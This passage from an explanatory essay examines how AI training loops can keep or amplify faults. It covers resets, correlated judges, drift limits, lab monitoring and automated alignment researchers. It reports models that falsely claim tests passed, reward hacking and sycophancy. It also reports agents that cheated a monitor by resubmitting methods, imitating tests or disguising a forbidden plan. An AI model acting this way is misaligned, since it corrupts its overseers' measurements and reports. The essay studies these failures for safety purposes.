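With $\alpha = 0.5$, this halves every change that fine-tuning made. They then returned the neurons most responsible for overconfident predictions to their original values. Reinforcement learning could then improve the over-trained model again, on both maths and agent tasks.

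The same remedy, adding variety, could also help a model find rewarded misbehaviour. For example, it could bring back false test reports in a model that had almost stopped making them. This does little harm if training penalizes false reports, and the variety may also bring back honest reports that a badly trained model had stopped making. But if training rewards false reports, the added variety gives it more of them to reinforce.

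Pulling a model back towards its initial version can improve training, but it can also preserve a fault the initial version already had. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly blended a model with its initial version while training it on the same data several times. They tried this because early overtraining can do lasting damage. When they trained a model 200 times on one small batch and then on the rest of the data, its maths performance never recovered. The blending improved results on maths and general reasoning.

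But suppose each blend halves the distance a model has moved from an early fault, and the round of training that follows moves it one more unit away. The distance after successive rounds is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. It never exceeds 2, so if removing the fault takes a move of 3, the model will never get there. Resets therefore suit a fault that appeared after the version developers return to. Neither study of language models measured what happens to a misaligned disposition.

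### Older checkpoints and fresh successors

Restarting from a checkpoint that predates a disposition should remove whatever later training put into the weights. Restarting would help most when false reports don't affect the score, because the model could then return to them only by chance. When false reports raise the score, the restored model would probably learn them again. When they lower it in the long run, restarting helps only if the older version still makes honest reports often enough to improve at them.

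A successor with new starting weights and fresh data could also avoid traits that pass between closely related models through text that seems clean. But it would still inherit some of the old model's judgements if that model had filtered its data or graded its answers. As with the reopened car plant in Fremont, switching to a new model avoids a period of weak results only if the old model can either keep working or stop while the new one learns.

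### Judges with different weaknesses

A better judge could move a model from one of the three cases to another. If a judge that checks the code replaces one that accepts every claimed pass, false reports lose points instead of earning them.

Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals that self-improvement can use, from formal verifiers such as proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of its own work at the bottom. They observe that researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement with stronger signals. They also cite a study of translation in which revision moved drafts towards the reviser's own habits instead of correcting errors. A model that wrongly treats a test as unnecessary when it writes a report may well do the same when it grades the report.

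Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of false reports. If $q$ is that share and $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes, both judges miss

$$q^2 + \rho q(1-q)$$

If two judges each miss 20% of false reports and their mistakes are independent ($\rho = 0$), only 4% of false reports get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. If the judges are copies that always agree, 20% get through, the same as with one judge. The reports that get through then become training examples, so the loop trains on the cases its judges handle worst.

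Two models with different weights can still make the same mistakes, because they may have learned from similar text or similar human ratings. In Africa and Mani's experiments, letting a separate reward model choose the answers rarely reduced sycophancy. Even an independent judge can lack the information it needs. *S³Gym* therefore has models estimate the value of their own moves but scores them with a program whose results they don't see. It also cites an audit of another game environment in which model judges identified the steps that affected the outcome no better than chance.

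Even a perfect judge of today's answers would not end a true competency trap, because a model with little practice at honest reporting would still score higher with false reports. Developers would also have to reward honest reports for a while so the model could practise, much as the researchers in Sialkot paid football makers to master a new tool. This combination of better scoring and temporary rewards remains untested on models.

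### Limits on how far a version may move

Developers can also check each new version before letting a loop continue. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measure how far a model's answers have moved from those of its first version:

$$\text{drift} = 0.38M + 0.12W + 0.21F + 0.29D$$

Here $M$ is the change in meaning, $W$ in vocabulary, $F$ in format and $D$ in the overall distribution of answers. They chose the weights and a drift limit of 0.44 using a small set of trial tasks. The loop stops if drift exceeds this limit, if the answers break every rule on an explicit list, or if quality seems likely to fall back.

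They tested this on a model with 8 billion weights that revised its answers for up to 20 cycles. Its average score rose from 0.67 to 0.80 in coding and from 0.69 to 0.81 in maths, with no rule violations. In truthfulness, the score rose only from 0.68 to 0.70, and the answers broke rules 170 times, including 91 fabrications. Average drift in the truthfulness tasks was 0.35, well below the limit, so checking average drift alone would have missed the faults that the explicit rules caught.

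Sahoo and colleagues assume that a loop without these safeguards would have drifted more, but they didn't run one for comparison. The cycles also worked by giving the model new prompts, so the results provide little evidence about changes that build up in weights.

Measuring from the first version has an advantage over comparing each version with the last. It could catch a slow loss of refusals, in which no single update makes much difference. But it treats the first version as the standard. Suppose a model begins by falsely reporting that all tests have passed, and two possible successors change its reports as follows:

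| New report | Meaning | Vocabulary | Format | Distribution | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A more polished false report | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| A detailed, honest account of failures | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.49 |

With these made-up figures, a drift limit would let the false report through and stop the honest one. The limit can therefore preserve an early fault whether false reports lose points, earn them or do neither. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors may miss misalignment already present in the baseline.

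Checks on new skills have a related weakness. An agent might save a new instruction only if it improves the agent's score, but Pu and colleagues cite research in which the scores used to accept changes rose while correctness by an outside measure fell. A coding test would also pass the inherited instruction to skip a website's identity check, as long as the code still worked. If an agent can rewrite the procedure that approves its changes, a check that worked for one version of the agent may not work for the next.

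Companies combine automatic checks with human decisions. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and then adopted new monitoring tools, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune adds that a model's written reasoning, which monitors can read, doesn't always reflect its actual motives.

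A fault in a model that helps build its successor can matter before the public uses that model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, mainly covers released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight. A review before staff start using a model would be better timed to interrupt the loop, but a reviewer who looked only for changes since the last version could still approve a model with a fault carried over from that version.

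### Automated alignment researchers

Developers could instead assign AI agents to look for ways to remove faults. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results. They worked for up to 48 hours, with about half an hour of training on one processor for each method. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

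Three to five public tests measured each fault. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one a method had closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A rise from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting one test. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability.

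All ten faults became less common, including on tests the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each but could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison therefore shows the value of repeated experiments more clearly than it shows that the agents had better judgement.

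The agents didn't explore very widely. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a well-known earlier approach. For power-seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another. But the agents changed methods on two other faults when an alternative worked better, and their scores kept rising even though their methods didn't become more varied. When the researchers required more novel ideas, the resulting method did much better in simulated conversations about power-seeking but worse in those about sycophancy.

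A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. A few agents imitated the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts, but they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An automated researcher that seeks reward could pass this fault on to the model it is supposed to correct.

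Chen, Wen and Kirchner also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint to 65% on an automated alignment test, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging for developers who want to use an older model to correct a stronger successor. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that same test score, and the test covered only the ten chosen faults.

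Such agents add a period of training where a known fault lowers the model's score. That could remove false reports when the main loop neither rewards nor penalizes them, and give a model practice at honest reports when those would earn more reward in the long run. If the main loop rewards false reports, its next rounds may bring them back. The researchers didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is worth testing because the Indian textile plants dropped about half of their new practices within nine years.

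The agents also need a test for the fault before they can work on it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest training a model to predict a successor's faults from those that developers found in earlier generations. Those past faults would be least helpful for predicting one that had been there from the start without anyone noticing.
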